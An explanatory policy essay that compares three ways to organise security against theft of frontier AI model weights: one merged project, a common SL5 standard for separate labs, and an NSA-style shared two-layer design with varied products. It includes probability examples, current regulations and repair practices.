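Some proposals for organising the security of whole labs would merge the leading labs into one project. Others would keep the labs separate and hold them all to one demanding standard. A third approach, which US government agencies already use for classified data, combines a shared design with a choice of products.

Nobody has tried any of these arrangements at frontier AI labs, so the case for each rests on expert judgement. They can still be compared on the chance of one theft, the chance of losing everything, the cost, and the speed of repair.

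### One project

Hadshar and Davidson examined a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any work a person can. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would have more money for security than any one lab, and would probably work closely enough with the US government to use the government's best protection.

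A merger could also lead foreign states to put more effort into stealing from the single national project and to start sooner, which would leave less time to build its defences. The attack surface (the points where an attacker could try to get in) depends partly on the number of projects and partly on the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small labs.

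Suppose three labs with 100 staff each are considering a merger. In a given year, each security design has a 10% chance of failing, and each employee has a 0.1% chance of helping a thief. If the labs stay separate, the chance of at least one theft is 46%. If they merge, it is 33% with the same 300 staff but 67% if the project grows to 1,000. These figures assume that every employee can reach the model weights. If only 50 of the 1,000 can, the chance falls to 14%, so limiting access matters more than the size of the project.

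One reader of the note replied that, for the same total resources, a merger should shrink the attack surface, because staff would check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. That saving could be large, since the think tank IFP estimates that leading labs have up to billions of lines of code. Forethought answered that a merged project might be much larger than the labs it replaced, for example if the government added many more staff to compete with China. The reader also doubted that early attacks would do much harm, because an early model is less useful to a thief. That is reassuring only if strong security is ready before the models become dangerous, which Forethought doubted.

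Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a merger's net effect on theft is unclear, because the weights would be harder to steal but thieves would want them more. They expected a merger to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to overcome stronger defences and would have more reason to try. They tentatively opposed a merger overall because it would concentrate power. They saw no reason in principle why the US government couldn't provide strong security for several projects or require it of them, though they noted that they are not security experts. If they are right about this, the security case for a merger is much weaker.

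Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a later note, proposes ways to make a single project a less tempting target and harder to steal from. Countries outside the project would get a share of its profits and could buy access to some models, as long as they didn't attack its members. The project would also encrypt its weights and divide them among nine founding countries. A suitable method of dividing them would make the pieces useless until enough were combined, so a thief would have to steal from several governments.

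Splitting the weights protects stored copies better than copies in use. Computers have to put the pieces together to run the model, and an attacker could target those computers instead. The note also proposes giving leaders of all nine countries access to switches that shut down the data centres. If any one government could use them alone, an attacker who wanted an outage could target the least secure of the nine.

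### One demanding standard for separate labs

A common standard mainly helps by strengthening the weakest labs. In the earlier example, five labs with yearly risks of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% had a 54.5% chance of at least one breach. If a standard brought the two weakest down to 10%, that chance would fall to 34%. The standard would have to bring every lab down to about 2.1% to match the 10% risk of the shared design in that example. The chance of all five being breached would stay close to zero, apart from the risk of flaws in shared components.

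The most ambitious attempt at such a standard is the work towards SL5, the top of RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it unless they change course.

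The task force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. Labs would keep their most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single facility, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Large data transfers between enclaves would require encrypted disks or similar media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. These restrictions would put a lab at a serious disadvantage in a race with others, so it might build the enclaves and then put off using them.

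Labs that meet the standard separately could still end up using the same hardware. The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and it identifies gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chip makers need years to add such features, so only one chip maker may have them ready in time.

Since the draft appeared, the team has begun building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to *Guy*, a staff profile from the research training programme MATS. The team also plans to work with NIST and the labs on voluntary industry standards, according to MATS's page for the team, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. A mock data centre could show how much isolation slows research, which is only a guess in the draft.

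Government could provide some of the missing protection. Private companies can interview an applicant's friends and search public records, but the task force doubts that this is enough to find a foreign agent, and asks whether labs need government vetting. Government contractors can buy encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than commercial ones, and may be able to use a trusted chip-making programme. IFP wants a national effort towards SL5 that involves the NSA, other intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy. Such help would make each lab harder to steal from, but the labs would have more of their defences in common. If every lab relied on the same government vetting, for instance, a spy who had passed it could apply to any of them.

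### What current rules require

No rule now in force requires labs to adopt a particular security design. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by truthfully describing a modest plan and carrying it out. Developers may leave details that would help attackers out of the published version, but must keep the full text for five years.

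The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death, injury or certain other catastrophic harm. A lab that discovers a theft before it causes such harm may therefore have no duty under this law to report it, although a prompt warning could help other labs that use the same software.

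The European Union goes further on substance. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the EU's AI Act, each lab names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others it expects. The code lists measures for protecting unreleased models, such as a register of every copy of the weights, encryption in storage and transit, and background checks. A lab may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the EU's AI Office.

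The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act on these companies since 2 August 2026. The code exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

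Newer US measures mostly concern what models can do, not how labs protect them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a presidential order of 2 June 2026 seeks voluntary government review, before release, of models that score high enough on a classified test of hacking ability. The Commerce Department's testing agreements with the labs are also voluntary. Its testing centre had completed more than 40 model assessments by May, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

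| Measure | Status | What it asks for | Common security design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill No. 53 | Binding in California | A published security plan that the developer follows | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | A security goal, plus listed measures or equivalents | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government review of models with strong hacking ability | No |
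| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Voluntary draft | Detailed controls, including an isolated network | Partly |

These rules allow diversity but do not ensure it. Neither the California law nor the code's security measures require labs to compare suppliers, so five labs could each comply and still depend on the same login system. The code also encourages labs to save effort by sharing methods and infrastructure for testing models. That is reasonable, but Irregular's tests in 2026 showed how one mistake in a shared set-up can affect several labs.

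### Two layers from different suppliers

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme offers a way to share a design without relying on one product. It lets US government agencies protect classified data with ordinary commercial products if they use two independent layers of encryption. For example, when an official connects a laptop to a classified network over the internet, the data travels through two nested encrypted tunnels, so an eavesdropper who breaks the outer one still finds encrypted data.

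Curtiss-Wright's *What is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)?*, a guide from a company that sells such equipment, explains that a second layer of security is there in case somebody sets up or uses the first one incorrectly, or exploits a flaw in it. Two layers therefore protect against attacks on configuration as well as technology. Having two separate labs, by contrast, gives careless staff twice as many chances to make a mistake.

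Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each of two layers, and the layers fail independently. The chance of defeating both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose the same two products protect separate entrances, either of which leads to the data. Both hold 90% of 90% of the time, or 81%, so the attacker has a 19% chance of getting in. Diversity therefore helps the defender when an attacker must defeat both products, but helps the attacker when defeating either one is enough.

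Shared flaws raise the chance that both products fail above 1%. In the next table, each product still has a 10% chance of failing, but some of that chance comes from a flaw that defeats both.

| Chance of a shared flaw defeating both | Attacker must defeat both | Attacker needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last two columns always add up to 20%, so a shared flaw raises the risk to layered defences by as much as it lowers the risk where an attacker needs only one of the two entrances. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw nearly doubles the risk to layered defences.

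The NSA's two layers do share some weaknesses. Both draw on the same short list of encryption algorithms, so a mathematical weakness in one algorithm could affect both. In the NSA's design for mobile users, both tunnels also end on the same laptop or phone, so an intruder who controls that device can read the data before either layer encrypts it.

The NSA also lets one manufacturer supply both layers if it can show that the two products' code differs significantly. The manufacturer has to document any overlap in hardware, encryption libraries and development teams. This check is sensible, but separate teams can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

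The SL5 draft uses this approach for links between a lab's sites, where it requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. It does not require different technologies for other components, though it recommends several suppliers for critical parts where possible. The draft also repeats NIST's warning that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Two layers make most sense at a few critical points, where staff can learn to run both products well.

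### Sharing a design but varying its parts

Agencies in the NSA programme choose their products from an approved list, so two agencies can follow the same design with different products. This is similar to the Air Force workshop's advice to combine a common desktop with automated diversity, except that people choose the variations instead of software producing them at random.

Suppose five labs adopt the same two-layer design and each choose two encryption products from a list of four. There are six possible pairs, so every lab can use a different one.

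| Products the attacker can defeat | Labs exposed if all use the same pair | Labs exposed if each uses a different pair |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | None |
| Two | Up to five | One at most |
| Three | Up to five | Two or three |
| Four | Five | Five |

Using different pairs of products makes it much harder to breach every lab, but it helps a thief who needs to breach only one, because that thief can look for the lab with the two weakest products. A short list of excellent products is therefore safer than a long list of mixed quality. The advantage of using different pairs disappears if all four products use the same flawed encryption library.

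With these limits in mind, the three arrangements compare roughly as follows.

| | One project | One standard, separate designs | Shared two-layer design, varied products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of one theft | Probably lower against criminals, unclear against leading states | Lower if the standard lifts the weakest labs | Low if the layers have few flaws in common |
| Chance of losing everything | The same as the chance of one theft | Very low, apart from common suppliers | Higher than with separate designs, but an attacker must defeat several products |
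| Cost | One set of defences, plus the merger | Highest, since each lab builds and checks its own | Shared design and testing, but two products at each critical point |
| Speed of repair | Fast if one body can act alone | Uneven, and each lab must find its own flaws | One warning and one fix can help many labs |

These entries are based on judgement rather than measurement. The expense of SL5 in particular could matter more than the other differences, because labs would have to isolate networks and accept slower research under any of the three proposals. The shared design covers only the parts that labs agree to standardise, so each lab would still have to guard against bribed staff and forgotten copies of the weights.

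### Who would decide, test and repair

The NSA programme divides responsibility among several bodies. The NSA writes each design and reviews it twice a year. Independent laboratories test the products. The agency that uses them is responsible for installing them correctly, applying updates and re-registering its system every year. A senior official accepts the risks in the design, and an official at the agency has to make sure that the finished system follows the design.

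AI labs that shared a design would need a similarly clear division of responsibility. A written rule might not have made anyone check that Irregular's test machines were offline, but each lab would at least have known whether it could rely on Irregular to check.

The labs could write a common design, since their security staff know how the labs work. The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Irregular's chief technology officer. But people who write a design tend to overlook its faults, and a fault they overlook would expose every lab. Outsiders should therefore test it, preferably in several teams using different methods. The EU code is weaker than this, since it calls for regular outside security reviews only if a lab's own expertise is inadequate.

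A government agency could provide independent testing and knowledge of foreign attackers, but secrecy might slow repairs. The NSA shares its classified assessments of weaknesses only with people who have a security clearance and access to classified systems. A lab without cleared staff might learn that it should replace a product but not why, or might hear about the danger late.

Replacing a flawed product can take longer than fixing it. The NSA moves products it no longer approves to an archived list. Agencies must replace them when they renew their yearly registration or change their systems, or immediately if the danger is serious enough. An agency can switch quickly only if another approved product suits its system, because testing a new one can take up to six months.

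The second layer protects the data while the lab replaces the broken one. Suppose the 10% chance of defeating each layer in the earlier example applies to a full year. Once attackers can defeat one layer, the yearly risk rises from 1% to 10%. If the lab needs six months to replace the broken product, it has about a 5% chance of a breach in that time. If it has a tested replacement ready and needs only a week, the chance is about 0.2%. Labs should therefore buy and test replacement products in advance, and practise switching to them.

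Each lab should also be free to drop a product without waiting for the others to agree. In the proposed international project, major decisions need a two-thirds vote, which may suit deciding when to release a model but would be far too slow for an urgent repair. A lab that drops a product should warn the others privately, because an attacker who notices several labs dropping it may guess that it has a flaw.

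Some parts of a common design can't be replaced quickly. If the AI chips that every lab uses have a flaw, a lab can't replace thousands of them in a week, and a competing chip may need different software. Until the chipmaker provides a fix, the lab can only tighten the defences around those machines, move its most valuable model to other hardware if it has any, or shut the model down.
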